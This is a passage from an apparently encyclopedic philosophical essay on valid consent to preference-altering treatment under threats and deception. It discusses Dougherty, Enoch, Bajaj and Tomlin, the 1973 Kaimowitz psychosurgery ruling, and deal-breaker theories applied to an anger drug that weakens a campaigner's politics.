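Dougherty's own explanation starts from what people can say to each other afterwards. Suppose the bully pinches his victim, and when she complains, he answers that she agreed. She can reply that he got her agreement by wronging her, so he can't rely on it and her complaint stands. By a complaint, Dougherty means grounds for objecting, which a person has whether or not they voice them. A man whose operation has left him too placid to object therefore has the same complaint as one who is furious.

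In its final form, the Complaint Principle makes a person's consent invalid, unless an exception applies, when three conditions hold:

1. The person consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on refusal.
2. The person has a legitimate complaint against someone's attaching that penalty to refusal.
3. The complaint concerns the way the penalty alters the person's incentives for refusing.

The first condition requires the penalty to make a difference. Suppose you have decided to let your sister stay in your spare room, and a villain then threatens to punish you if you change your mind. If you would have let her stay anyway, your consent can still be valid. The condition refers to "someone" rather than to the person who receives the consent, so that it covers the woman who asks a stranger to pinch her.

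The second condition concerns attaching the penalty to refusal, which can be wrong even if imposing the penalty would not be. Dougherty imagines a politician who has sent racist emails. A blackmailer threatens to give them to the press unless the politician undresses in front of him. The politician could not complain if the blackmailer just published the emails, since the public has an interest in knowing about them, but he can complain that the blackmailer is using them to make him undress. Dougherty admits he can't fully explain why, and blackmail has long puzzled philosophers.

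This condition leaves room to disagree with Wertheimer about the sister who pays her brother's rent out of kindness. She may be free to stop paying but not free to use the rent to get him to agree to have part of his brain destroyed. The Complaint Principle does not settle whether she is, because it depends on a separate account of which ways of influencing people are wrong. Dougherty openly relies on such an account, but denies that this is circular, because we can ask whether a threat is a wrongful way to control someone's behaviour before we ask how it affects their consent.

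The third condition excludes complaints that have nothing to do with the pressure. Suppose the customer in Boycott is the club owner's husband, and his threat humiliates her in front of her friends. He wrongs her, but her consent is still valid because her complaint is about the humiliation, not about the threatened loss of his business.

Dougherty sets no minimum for how bad a threatened penalty must be to invalidate consent, whereas Wertheimer requires that it be reasonable for the person to give in rather than suffer the penalty. Dougherty thinks a minimum makes sense when someone pleads duress as a defence for having done wrong, since we expect people to endure a lot before they harm others. He sees no reason to expect the same of people who are only trying to keep a right of their own.

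### When the threat comes from someone else

Dougherty makes an exception to the Complaint Principle for cases like the teapot. Under the Authorization Principle, consent is valid if a person sincerely authorises a recipient to act on their behalf, in circumstances the recipient cannot control. The authorisation is sincere if the person wants the act done, all things considered, given the options available.

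One way to apply the test is to imagine that the victim could control the other person's movements. The woman with the vase would make the bystander smash the teapot, so her request is sincere. The woman who asked for a pinch would keep the stranger still. The exception never helps someone who gets consent through his own threat, because a victim who could control him would make him withdraw the threat.

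Suppose the man with the temper has a sister who wrongly withholds his inheritance until he has the operation. The surgeon has no part in this and can't make her pay. If the man would rather have the operation than go without the money, and asks for it for that reason, he gives the surgeon valid consent. But suppose instead that his sister will pay as soon as she sees a signed consent form, whether or not anyone operates, and he signs it hoping that nobody will. In that case, the signed form doesn't give the surgeon permission to operate.

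Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He asks why it should matter who receives the consent if coercion has already undermined it. Suppose Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy. If Goodguy pays Badguy to leave him alone, Badguy has no right to the money. But if Goodguy hires a bodyguard, the bodyguard can keep his fee, even though Goodguy would not have hired him without the threat.

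One might answer that Goodguy's consent is valid towards the bodyguard and invalid towards Badguy. Enoch thinks this is on the right track but needs an explanation. He proposes that people always consent to one thing *rather than another*, just as they prefer one thing to another. Someone with toothache wants to go to the dentist rather than stay in pain, but not rather than never have had toothache. Likewise, Goodguy consents to paying rather than being beaten, but not to paying rather than keeping his money and being left alone.

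Whether a threat invalidates consent depends on what the person is entitled to from whoever receives the consent. Suppose Badguy threatens to beat Goodguy unless he pays. Badguy owes it to Goodguy to leave him alone, so Goodguy's consent to paying him is invalid. If Goodguy instead pays a bodyguard for protection, his consent can be valid, because the bodyguard doesn't owe him free protection and can treat the threat as part of the circumstances. But if the bodyguard is working with Badguy, he can't treat the threat that way, and the consent is invalid.

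Enoch's account also explains why the other person's knowledge can matter. Suppose Badguy orders Goodguy to pay a bystander. If the bystander knows why he is being paid and can easily hold the money until the danger has passed, he owes it to Goodguy to do so. Goodguy never consented to his keeping the money rather than looking after it. A surgeon who knows about the sister's threat can't later restore brain tissue removed from the brother. But if a reversible treatment would also satisfy the sister, Enoch's reasoning suggests that the surgeon should offer it first, and that otherwise the brother's consent to surgery may not be valid.

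#### Whether the person is still wronged

Dougherty and Enoch both allow that consent can be fully valid when the threat comes from someone other than the person receiving it. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting under Coercion*, disagree. In their main cases, one man threatens to kill a woman, and another man, who has no part in the threat, overhears. In the first case, she will die unless she has sex with the man who overhears, and in the second, she will die unless she *consents* to sex with him, so her "yes" is enough to save her. She says yes in both. Bajaj and Tomlin accept that he may go ahead in the first case if that is the only way to save her life, and that he seriously wrongs her if he does so in the second.

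They reject the explanation that her consent is fully valid in the first case and invalid in the second. The cases differ only in whether the sex is needed to save her, and an act's consequences do not usually determine whether someone has validly consented to it. They propose that severe coercion leaves her consent at most partially valid. This partial consent weakens the man's duty not to have sex with her but does not remove it. Saving her life outweighs the weakened duty, though it would not outweigh the full duty he would have if she had refused. He therefore acts permissibly but still wrongs her.

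Dougherty's Authorization Principle offers a reply to the argument about consequences. If the woman could control the man's movements, she would have him go ahead in the first case and do nothing in the second. The consequences matter because they affect what she sincerely wants him to do. This is a good reply to the charge that the distinction is arbitrary, but it does not show that she has no complaint against him.

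Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, argues that consent can be valid even when a third party's threat motivated it. He uses a case from Joseph Millum in which a man threatens to beat up a woman unless she gets a tattoo at a particular parlour. The tattooist does not want to tattoo her but cannot protect her in any other way, and she asks him to do it. Millum thinks that her consent is invalid but that the tattooist may proceed because they have reached a reasonable joint decision. Kiener thinks her consent is valid because the tattooist did not use coercion to obtain it. She can demand an apology from the man who threatened her, but it would be odd to demand one from the tattooist. The tattooist also cannot justify the tattoo simply on the grounds that it is less harmful than a beating, since that would allow him to tattoo her even if she refused.

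Bajaj and Tomlin's account avoids the last problem, because a refusal does not weaken the duty. The disagreement is therefore about whether the tattooist, or the man in their own case, owes the woman anything for what he did. Kiener's answer is convincing for a tattoo but less so for sex. Brain surgery that alters a person's desires seems closer to sex, since it is hard to think of a more intimate intrusion. If Bajaj and Tomlin are right, a surgeon who operates on the brother because of his sister's threat may be justified but still owes him an apology and perhaps help with the effects.

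### Consent that is partly valid

Dougherty developed the idea of partially valid consent for cases of minor pressure from the person who receives the consent, and Bajaj and Tomlin later applied it to threats from third parties. In the fullest treatment, *Consent under duress* (2024), Dougherty argues that minor duress can also undermine consent, but to a lesser degree than a threat of violence. Fully valid consent removes the wrong, partially valid consent makes it less serious, and fully invalid consent has no effect on it.

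Suppose a woman tells her husband that she will insult him every evening until he starts taking pills that make him calmer. He gives in, and she hands him the pills. She has treated him worse than if he had wanted them, but not as badly as if she had slipped them into his food. If consent can only be valid or invalid, we have to treat his case like one of these two. Dougherty's 2019 principle, which sets no minimum on how bad a threatened penalty must be to invalidate consent, would treat it like the secret drugging. If validity comes in degrees, Dougherty can say that small threats make consent less valid without treating them like large ones.

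One objection to the idea of partially valid consent is that people who need consent have to decide whether to act. A surgeon whose patient's consent is only partially valid must still either operate or not. Dougherty can reply that she should not operate without some further justification, because partially valid consent still leaves a wrong. But few people agree to a major change in themselves without some pressure from family or an employer, so a great many people may be wronging each other. Enoch, who accepts that consent comes in degrees, similarly worries that if any background injustice invalidates consent, almost no consent in the real world is valid.

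Dougherty's partial answer is that pressure counts against consent only if the person has a legitimate complaint about it. A wife who tells her husband she is unhappy about his temper has imposed no penalty he can legitimately complain about. Even so, degrees of validity are more useful for deciding afterwards how much someone should apologise than for deciding beforehand whether to operate. The law may also need a sharper line. Dempsey, whom Enoch cites, thinks the moral effects of consent come in degrees but the legal effects do not.

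### John Doe and the Lafayette Clinic

In all these cases someone faces a definite penalty for refusing. The man with the temper is based on a patient in the Michigan case *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, but that patient had received no ultimatum. The Wayne County Circuit Court called him John Doe in its judgment of 10 July 1973. Another court had committed him to a state hospital in 1955 as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He was accused of murdering and then raping a student nurse at a hospital where he was a patient, but he never stood trial.

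John Doe had been confined at Ionia State Hospital for more than 17 years when two doctors from the Lafayette Clinic, Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, planned a study of uncontrollable aggression with money from the state legislature. They wanted to recruit 24 patients and compare surgery on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, with a drug that acts on male hormones. Doe was the only suitable candidate they found for the surgery.

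He signed an "informed consent" form on 27 October 1972. Under the plan it described, doctors would first put fine wires into his brain to record its electrical activity, and pass weak currents through them to see whether any point triggered violence or "unlawful sexuality". They would then destroy any small disturbed area with a current and cut out any larger one. The form listed risks including infection, paralysis, difficulty with thinking and death. It did not mention the apathy and blunted emotions that the court later described, so he would have learned very little from it about how the surgery might change what he cared about.

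His parents also signed, though they later testified that they had agreed only to the wires. Rodin set up two committees of three men each, one to review the science and the other to review the consent. The consent committee consisted of a professor of law and psychiatry, a Catholic monsignor and an accountant. Both committees approved. The doctors planned to insert the wires on about 15 January 1973, but early that month Kaimowitz, who brought the case on John Doe's behalf, learned of the plan and told the *Detroit Free Press*. After the publicity and the lawsuit, the state stopped the funding and the doctors dropped the project. The judges still ruled on the case because someone could revive the project.

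#### What the court found

The judges held that a mental patient detained against his will cannot give valid consent to experimental brain surgery of this kind. They considered the three elements of informed consent in turn.

The judges accepted that a detained patient might be intelligent enough to understand the operation, and the study required an IQ of at least 80. But they thought that long confinement wears down a person's competence to make such a decision. Hospital staff had made nearly every important decision for John Doe for 17 years, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted.

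They found that so little was known about the surgery's effects that knowledgeable consent was "literally impossible". Vernon Mark, a leading advocate of psychosurgery, had warned the doctors about this. When Rodin described the project to him, Mark said the doctors had no ethical right to operate on the amygdala of patients without epilepsy.

On voluntariness, the judges pointed out that a patient's release might depend on cooperating with the staff. The staff also controlled small things that had come to matter a great deal to John Doe, such as having a lamp in his room or going on a picnic with his family. He had agreed to the operation partly to show the doctors he was cooperative. One witness, Dr Andrew Watson, preferred the word "pressure" because "coercion" suggested that someone was applying it deliberately. The judges described the atmosphere as inherently coercive even if nobody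 put direct pressure on the patient.

The judges demanded more of consent to dangerous, experimental surgery than of consent to having an appendix out. They held that detained patients could still agree to accepted forms of brain surgery. If this operation became an accepted treatment, patients might be able to agree to it too, with proper review. The judges also relied on the US Constitution, reasoning that the freedom to express ideas is meaningless without the freedom to generate them, and that the right to privacy protects the mind.

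#### Whether he changed his mind

John Doe did not withdraw his consent to the surgery as soon as he saw another way out. On 12 January 1973, when Doe was still detained and the case had received extensive publicity, a member of the committee that had reviewed his consent asked whether he would want the surgery if he were not confined. He said yes, if tests showed that it would help. He also said that the surgery was not a way to obtain his release, but that it would be a step towards it. In March the court ruled that his detention was unconstitutional, and it later ordered his release. According to a note in the judgment, he withdrew all consent once he was free and back in the community.

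The judges thought this contrast important, and it does suggest that confinement had influenced him. But by then, witnesses had also described the dangers of the operation in court, and Watson had said that he could safely be released without it. Either might have changed his mind even if he had remained in the hospital.

### Whether a principle about penalties explains the ruling

Nobody told John Doe that he would stay locked up if he refused. That alone does not rule out duress, since the woman in Reputation receives no threat either. *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty, 2020) extends Dougherty's view to people who do not know what will happen if they refuse. Under his Subjective Principle, someone's consent is invalid if they give it because they believe, or think there is some chance, that they would suffer a penalty for refusing, and that penalty would be illegitimate.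 For example, a person forced to dance at gunpoint is equally coerced whether or not the gun is loaded.

This fits John Doe fairly well. He seems to have thought that the surgery might help him get released, and so presumably that refusing might prolong his detention. Since his detention was unconstitutional, prolonging it would have wronged him. It is less clear that he would have refused without the prospect of release. He said he would want the operation anyway, and the judges found only that he had agreed "partly" to appear cooperative. If he would have consented just to be rid of his rages, neither of Dougherty's principles invalidates his consent.

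The Subjective Principle is also demanding for doctors. A surgeon who has made no threat, and does not know that the patient fears one, may act in good faith on consent that turns out to be invalid. Dougherty accepts this drawback for the sake of protecting the person who consents. In a locked hospital the demand seems reasonable, because any doctor there can guess that patients worry about their release.

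The greater difficulty is that the judges' decision covered every involuntarily detained mental patient in the state system, not only John Doe, and the state was entitled to detain some of these patients. For those patients, staying in hospital is not in itself an illegitimate penalty. Dougherty gives an example of a legitimate penalty in which a coach will drop a player from the team unless he takes a steroid test, and the player's consent to the test is valid.

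A lawfully detained patient might still be able to complain if the hospital made his release depend on dangerous research, just as the politician could complain about the use of his emails. But suppose his release doesn't depend on the research, he knows this, and he agrees because he has spent years learning to please the staff. He neither faces nor fears a penalty, so a principle about penalties doesn't apply. Dougherty deliberately leaves pressure from social structures out of his 2019 account. He suggests that one might begin by asking which parts of their surroundings people have to accept when they decide, and which they can still complain about. That would help with the lamp and the picnics, which the hospital could have granted unconditionally. It helps less with a man who has lost the habit of deciding for himself. In his case, the court's finding about competence explains more about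 why his consent is invalid than its finding about coercion does.

The finding about knowledge would apply to anyone. If nobody knows enough about an operation to consent to it, a free man can't consent either, and detained patients need no special rule.

### Denying detained people a choice

The judges acknowledged that people are generally free to decide whether to take part in medical experiments. Under their ruling, a man tormented by his own rages could ask for experimental surgery if he was free, but not if he was detained. Yet a detained man may have more reason to want the surgery, since his rages may be what keeps him locked up. Ruling out his consent in advance takes away one of the few important decisions he has left. The judges thought that having other people decide everything for him had damaged his competence, and their ruling gives him even less to decide.

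The doctors' side argued that the pressure couldn't have been irresistible, because 13 other patients at Ionia had written to say that they did not want the surgery. The judges replied that there was no evidence that anyone had tried to obtain those patients' consent. This reply is fair, but it is also a reason against a blanket rule, because if the pressure varies so much with the circumstances, someone could examine each patient's circumstances.

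A less drastic approach would be to remove the pressure and leave the choice. The judgment quotes a proposal by Paul Freund, a Harvard law professor, that prison experiments should never involve a promise of parole, and that parole boards should not routinely deny parole to prisoners who don't take part. People outside the hospital could also decide on a patient's release without knowing whether he had agreed to the surgery. These measures would address many of the objections based on Dougherty's principles. But they would not restore a man's confidence to disagree with his doctors after 17 years of depending on them, and a hospital might struggle to convince him that his choice would not affect his release.

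The ban is easiest to defend for a patient who is likely to be released. He can wait and say what he wants once the staff no longer control his life, as John Doe did. But a patient who will never be released can never have the operation under this rule, however long and consistently he has asked for it.

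## Informed and uninformed consent: which missing facts matter

The consent form John Doe signed in 1972 listed the risks of infection and paralysis but not of apathy. A person can lack a fact like this even if no one threatens or confines him.

Suppose the man with the violent temper has spent ten years campaigning against evictions in his city. A doctor offers him a drug that reduces anger, and he agrees to take it. The drug works, but it also weakens his attachment to the campaign. He stops going to meetings, and he no longer cares much when a family loses its home. He would have refused the drug if he had known about this effect, so the effect is a deal-breaker for him.

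### Four ways to lack a fact

The campaigner could have missed this fact in several ways. The doctor might have lied and told him the drug wouldn't affect his politics, or she might have said nothing about it. She might have given him a leaflet about "attenuated ideological salience" that he read but didn't understand. Or he might have stopped her as she began to list the side effects, because he only wanted to be calmer and would rather not hear them.

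His consent is uninformed in all these cases, because he doesn't grasp a fact that bears on his decision. It would be informed if he had read about the effect in a newspaper, even if the doctor had told him nothing. Whether it is valid is a separate question. Philosophers agree that some lies make his consent invalid, but disagree about which ones. Silence is harder to judge, because its effect on validity depends on what the doctor knew and what he could expect her to mention. If she explained the effect properly and he misunderstood, she may have done all she owed him. If he chose not to hear about it, he may have given up his claim to be told, in which case his consent would be uninformed but valid.

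Withholding information can be a form of deception. Bromwich and Millum (2018) point out in *Lies, Control, and Consent* that a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one deceives the patient, who will take the list to be complete, even though everything the doctor said is true.

### Lies about the act and lies that induce agreement

Under the traditional legal rule, a lie cancels consent only if it deceives someone about what he is doing. *Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Ichikawa, 2021) illustrates the rule with two contracts. Someone who signs a contract believing it is a Christmas card is wrong about what he is doing, and lawyers call this fraud in the factum. Someone who signs away his house because he is falsely told that the bank is about to take it knows what he is doing, but does it for a false reason. Lawyers call this fraud in the inducement.

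Joel Feinberg discussed this distinction in 1986, and Lazenby and Gabriel (2017), in *Permissible Secrets*, read him as defending it. Feinberg also wrote that deception can make consent less voluntary by degrees, which is hard to reconcile with a single dividing line.

How the rule applies to the campaigner depends on how we describe what he agreed to. If he agreed to swallow a certain drug, the change in his politics is a side effect and his consent is valid. If he agreed to a change in what he cares about, the doctor misled him about the act itself. The second description seems better, because a preference change consists of the alterations it makes to someone's preferences, and this one altered a preference he never agreed to change. A hip replacement, by contrast, is the same operation whatever its side effects.

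### The deal-breaker argument

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, rejects the traditional distinction. His argument is about sex:

1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent.
2. Anyone who deceives another person into sex has sex with them without their valid consent.
3. It is therefore seriously wrong to deceive someone into sex.

He uses "deceive into sex" in a narrow sense. The lie has to be about the sexual encounter, including facts about the other person, and it has to hide a deal-breaker. Someone who pretends to like a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation has not deceived the stranger into sex if knowing about the pretense would have made no difference to the stranger by the time they had sex.

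Dougherty supports the first premise by appealing to rights. He argues that violating a right is more wrong the more people care about the control it gives them, and that people care a great deal about control over sexual contact. He doesn't think harm can explain the wrong, because having sex with a comatose patient is seriously wrong even if she suffers no injury and never finds out.

The second premise is more controversial. Dougherty imagines that Chloe wants to sleep with Victoria, a hippie who only sleeps with people who share her love of nature and peace. Chloe says she went to a war zone as an aid worker, though she was there as a soldier. Most people accept that a woman has not validly consented if she mistakes an impostor for her lover. To count Victoria's consent as valid, they have to say that some facts about a partner matter more than others, and Dougherty thinks Victoria should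 decide which ones do.

He also offers a non-sexual comparison. He loathes Chihuahuas, so when his friend Aisha wants to leave hers in his flat, she tells him it is a Great Dane. His agreement to let in a dog does not cover the Chihuahua.

His last argument is that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy one with rabies, even if rabies never crosses their mind. Similarly, he argues, consent does not cover an event if any feature of it would have led the person to refuse.

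#### What carries over to a preference change

The case for the second premise relies on examples about dogs and puppies as well as sex, so it applies to drugs too. Just as Chloe has no business deciding what should matter to Victoria, a doctor has no business deciding that the campaign matters less than the temper. The first premise must be replaced with the claim that it is seriously wrong to change what someone values without their valid consent. A right against mental interference would support this claim. By Dougherty's reasoning, the seriousness of the wrong would depend on how much people care about controlling the value in question. They probably care a lot about controlling their political commitments and very little about controlling their taste in breakfast cereal.

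Preference change also makes the idea of a deal-breaker harder to apply. Dougherty's test is whether the person would still have been happy to go along with the event if they had known about all its features. The campaigner would say no before he takes the drug, but might not mind afterwards. Bromwich and Millum object that Dougherty's account lets a later change of heart turn invalid consent into valid consent, as when a woman learns that her lover was married and finds that she doesn't mind. The problem is worse here because the drug itself causes the change of heart. Dougherty's test has to use the preferences the campaigner had when he agreed, because otherwise the drug could make his consent valid by removing his objection.

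A fact that would have put someone off is not always a deal-breaker. Lazenby and Gabriel describe a person with a phobia of spiders who wishes they didn't have it. Their partner hides a spider tattoo with make-up. The tattoo would have frightened the person off, but they don't object to sex with someone who has one. Similarly, the campaigner may have wished for years that the campaign had less of a hold on him. If that hold is the only thing that would have made him refuse the drug, the drug's effect on the campaign may not be a deal-breaker.

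### Facts that seem too minor to matter

Critics think Dougherty's test invalidates too much consent. Tilton and Ichikawa borrow an example from Hallie Liberto in which a woman has sex knowing that she has a small chance of getting pregnant. She gets pregnant, and would have refused if she had known this would happen. She still consented, because she accepted the risk. Likewise, if the doctor had told the campaigner that the drug weakens political commitment in 1 patient in 50, and he turned out to be the one, he would still have consented, even if he regretted his decision.

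This casts some doubt on the Michigan court's finding that nobody could knowledgeably consent to the experimental surgery because doctors knew so little about its effects. If people can accept a risk of 1 in 50, perhaps they can also accept a risk of unknown size, provided that someone tells them it is unknown and gives them some idea of what could go wrong.

A fact can also count as a deal-breaker under Dougherty's test even if the person would consent after learning the whole truth. Tilton and Ichikawa imagine Janet, who would never knowingly sleep with a registered Republican. Ted is one, but only so that he can vote for the most liberal candidate in the party's primary, and Janet would approve if she knew why. Suppose the drug weakens the campaigner's commitment for only a week. He would refuse if he learned only that it weakens his commitment, but agree if he also learned that the effect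 wears off. It would be strange if not knowing the first fact made his consent invalid, since he would have agreed if he had known both.

The obvious way to decide whether missing facts matter is to ask what the person would have done if he had known all the facts. Tilton and Ichikawa doubt that such tests will work, because philosophers have failed to define knowledge using very similar ones. This gives us reason to doubt that we can define informed consent exactly, but the test seems good enough for a doctor who has to explain a drug with a short list of known effects.

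Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, objects that Dougherty treats all deal-breakers alike. In one example, a man dyes his hair to hide his age from a woman who avoids older men, but she likes him so much that she might easily have agreed anyway. In another, a man lies about his religion to a woman who would rather die than sleep with someone outside her faith. Manson measures the strength of a deal-breaker by how different things would have to be for the person to know the truth and still agree. On the theory he defends, only strong deal-breakers invalidate consent. The campaigner's consent would then be invalid if the campaign is the centre of his life, but perhaps not if he was about to give it up.

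Bromwich and Millum reply that a woman whose lover lied to her need not be consoled by hearing that she would have agreed if her life had been slightly different. He lied to her in the life she actually has, and he controlled her decision just as fully whether or not she was close to agreeing. They seem right about his control, but how close she was to agreeing may still affect how badly he wronged her. Dougherty's later proposal that consent under duress can be valid to different degrees would allow for this.

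### What the other party knew

Dougherty's test doesn't depend on whether the other party knew about the deal-breaker. He imagines that Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid but thinks Candace is fully excused. If Candace had known and kept quiet, she would not have had Courtney's consent, and he doesn't see how what Candace knows could affect whether Courtney consents.

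Bromwich and Millum think that Dougherty's account asks too much of people. Anyone with good reason to suspect that consent is invalid has a duty to check, as a doctor does when a patient seems confused after a head injury. Two people on a first date can be fairly sure that some fact about one of them would put the other off, so on Dougherty's account they would have to spend an hour or so going through possible deal-breakers before having sex.

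Bromwich and Millum think Dougherty confuses what a person must understand with what the other party must disclose. In their view, a lie invalidates consent in the same way as a threat, by giving one person illegitimate control over another's decision. A woman could get $50 from a man by threatening to post intimate pictures of him online or, knowing that he worries about refugees, by pretending to collect for a charity that helps refugee children. But someone can only control another person by hiding a fact if they have reason to think it would change that person's decision. If the campaigner's doctor has never heard of the drug's effect on political commitment, she isn't controlling him, and his consent can be valid.

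Lazenby and Gabriel think that people sometimes have to volunteer the truth. In one of their cases, Ikuyo learns from a friend that Jean-Luc wrongly believes she is a Mormon, and that he is opposed to having sex with anyone who isn't. She did nothing to cause his mistake, but she sleeps with him without correcting it, and they think that she seriously wrongs him. On their account, a person has enough information to consent if they have all the information they have a right to. They have a right to a fact when:

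1. it is a deal-breaker for them,
2. the other party has no sufficiently strong interest in keeping it private,
3. the other party knows it, or is responsible for not knowing it, and
4. they have not waived or forfeited their right to it.

The third condition matters most for drugs. If the doctor has a safety notice about the effect but hasn't read it, she is responsible for not knowing, and the campaigner's consent is invalid, but if no trial could have detected the effect, his consent can be valid. Bromwich and Millum's account less easily explains why the unread notice makes consent invalid, because a doctor can't use a fact she doesn't know to control her patient. Lazenby and Gabriel's account suits medicine better here, since patients depend on doctors to read such notices.

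The privacy condition mainly protects lovers. For example, a woman doesn't have to tell each new partner that she was once raped. A doctor has no comparable interest in hiding what a drug does. She doesn't have to say how she votes, but if she recommended the drug because of her politics, the campaigner might have a separate complaint about her hidden motives.

### Not understanding, and not wanting to know

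Lazenby and Gabriel think the duty to disclose ends with a reasonable attempt to communicate. If a woman tells her partner that she doesn't love him and he only pretends to believe her, she has done enough, because nobody can guarantee what another person takes in. An excessively complicated explanation is not a reasonable attempt, so the leaflet about "attenuated ideological salience" would not meet the duty. But if the doctor said plainly, "You may stop caring about your campaign," and the man seemed to follow, his consent could be valid on their account even if he had misunderstood.

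Bromwich and Millum also require understanding, so a clear explanation might not be enough for them. This difference matters for preference change because people may find it hard to believe they could stop caring about something central to their lives. The doctor can check whether the patient understands by asking him to describe the effect in his own words, though perhaps no explanation can convey what it would be like.

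People can also give up their right to be told a fact, either explicitly or, Lazenby and Gabriel argue, by not asking questions. If two people have sex without asking questions, each gives up the right to be told facts that the other could not reasonably have expected to matter. For example, Liam doesn't wrong Miranda by failing to mention that he went to a private school, even if she would have refused had she known. But Julia does wrong Katie by failing to mention that she is married, because most people would want to know. Someone can even give up a right by accident, much as they can give away a favourite jacket by leaving it in a bag of clothes for a charity shop.

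Most patients would want to know that a drug could change their politics, so the campaigner doesn't waive his right to be told this just by not asking. It is less clear what he waives if he tells the doctor to skip the side effects, since he is probably thinking of headaches and nausea. The comparison with the jacket suggests that he has given up his right to hear about all of them, but Dougherty's principle that people waive only the rights they intend to waive suggests that he hasn't.

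Dougherty's principle seems safer when the missing fact is about a preference change, because the man may no longer want to object by the time he finds out. The doctor could tell him that one of the effects is on what he cares about, and ask whether he would still rather not hear what it is. If he declined to hear it, he would know what kind of fact he was choosing not to learn, and she could rely on his consent.

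### Valid consent to a different treatment

Tilton and Ichikawa think that whether missing facts make consent invalid is usually the wrong question. In one of their cases, Evelyn agrees to sex with a condom, and Bryson, who has lied about being willing to wear one, secretly takes it off. They think her consent was perfectly valid but covered only sex with a condom. If Bryson had changed his mind and kept the condom on, he would not have violated her sexual rights, so her "yes" must have permitted something.

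The same reasoning applies to the drug. Suppose the doctor lies about its effect on the campaigner's politics, but then has second thoughts and gives him a different drug that only reduces anger. He can complain about the lie but not about the treatment, because he received what he agreed to. If she gives him the original drug, he receives something he never agreed to.

This depends on what his "yes" covered. Tilton and Ichikawa think convention settles what a "yes" covers when the person has not been explicit. If Laura tells Ravi at the end of a date that he may kiss her, he may kiss her lips and touch her face, but not kiss her buttocks, although neither of them has mentioned any of this. People with unusual preferences have to state them.

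Manson distinguishes offers to anyone who meets a condition from offers to a particular person. Someone who puts out clothes with a sign saying "Free clothes for the homeless" has not given them to a passer-by with a home. But if she leaves them in a parcel labelled for Bob, wrongly thinking that he is homeless, Bob may take them. Manson thinks that consent to sex is usually like the parcel, because it is for a particular person. Consent to a drug seems more like the sign, because the campaigner would have taken any drug that made him calmer and didn't change his other commitments.

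However, convention protects the patient only weakly. There may be no settled convention about whether agreeing to an anger treatment includes agreeing to a change in one's politics. Worse, in a society where doctors regard political protest as a symptom of anger, agreeing to treatment might by convention include agreeing to lose the urge to protest. Tilton and Ichikawa accept that unjust conventions can affect what people agree to, and say the remedy is to change those conventions. That doesn't help a patient who didn't know he needed to make an exception for his politics.

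Their account also doesn't explain why some lies invalidate consent, as they acknowledge. If a surgeon tells a healthy patient that he needs an operation, the patient may know exactly what the surgeon will do, yet his consent still seems invalid. Bromwich and Millum can explain this by the surgeon's control over the patient's decision, and the two accounts are compatible to that extent.

The accounts would judge the campaigner's case roughly as follows, assuming that he has not waived any information:

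| Account | The doctor lied | The doctor knew and kept quiet | Nobody could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional legal distinction | Invalid only if the effect on his politics makes this a different act | The same, if her silence deceived him | Valid |
| Dougherty | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid, but the doctor has a full excuse |
| Degrees of voluntariness, defended by Manson | Invalid if the deal-breaker is strong | The same, if her silence deceived him | Valid |
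| Bromwich and Millum | Invalid if she had reason to think the effect would change his decision | The same, if her silence deceived him | Valid |
| Lazenby and Gabriel | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Tilton and Ichikawa | Valid, but does not cover this drug if a "yes" to anger treatment excludes such effects | The same | The same |

### What lay people think

Most lay people are more lenient about deception than any of these philosophers. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) reports five studies of what ordinary Americans think consent is. Large majorities thought that someone who was deliberately tricked into accepting an offer they would otherwise have refused had still given valid consent. This result held in more than two dozen scenarios, covering sex, surgery, medical research, warrantless police searches, and contracts.

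The respondents might just have been using the word "consent" loosely. To test this, Sommers compared agreement obtained by deception with no agreement at all, in a sexual scenario and a medical one, and concluded that people really thought the victim of deception had waived a right. Another study compared deception with coercion and incapacity, and respondents largely agreed that the latter two invalidate consent. In the last two studies, Sommers looked at why people treat some lies differently from others, and found a pattern very like the old legal distinction between lies about the nature of an activity and lies about something tangential to it.

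These results weaken one of Dougherty's arguments, but they don't show that he is wrong, and Sommers warns against inferring moral truths from surveys. Dougherty suggests that people excuse lies about sex because of outdated, moralistic ideas about which reasons for refusing sex are good ones, and that their firmer convictions about other areas of life support his view. If most people also think that a patient validly consents to surgery when the doctor has lied, moralism about sex can't be the whole explanation, and many people lack the firmer convictions he appeals to.

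Sommers also points out that victims of deception may not complain, because they wrongly believe they have waived their rights. The campaigner may keep quiet because he thinks he agreed to the drug, or because he no longer cares enough about the campaign to mind.

### Facts that bear on a preference change

A doctor doesn't have to know which account is correct to decide what to tell a patient. Five kinds of fact are likely to matter to almost anyone who is deciding whether to let someone change their preferences:

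- The target of the change. The campaigner needs to know whether the drug removes his anger or only sedates him, and whether it affects all anger or just the sudden rages.
- The method. A drug gives him no reasons to examine, so he may not be able to tell which of his new opinions he owes to it.
- Permanence. He needs to know how long the effect lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether he is still likely to want that once the drug has worked.
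- Effects on his other values. The doctor can't list everything he cares about, so she has to ask him. He may not know himself that anger at landlords is what gets him to meetings. If nobody has studied a drug's effects on political or religious commitments, she should tell him that too, and not let him take her silence as reassurance.
- The alternatives, including doing nothing. If an anger-management course would help him nearly as much and leave the campaign alone, he could know everything about the drug and still lack the fact most likely to change his mind.

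## Consent when the other party hides its reasons

Suppose the doctor tells the campaigner everything on that list. She explains that the drug will calm him but will probably weaken his attachment to the campaign against evictions, that he can stop taking it, and that an anger-management course might work nearly as well. He has been exhausted for years, and he agrees to take the drug. She doesn't tell him that she rents out several flats and suggested the drug because she wants the campaign to lose its best organiser.

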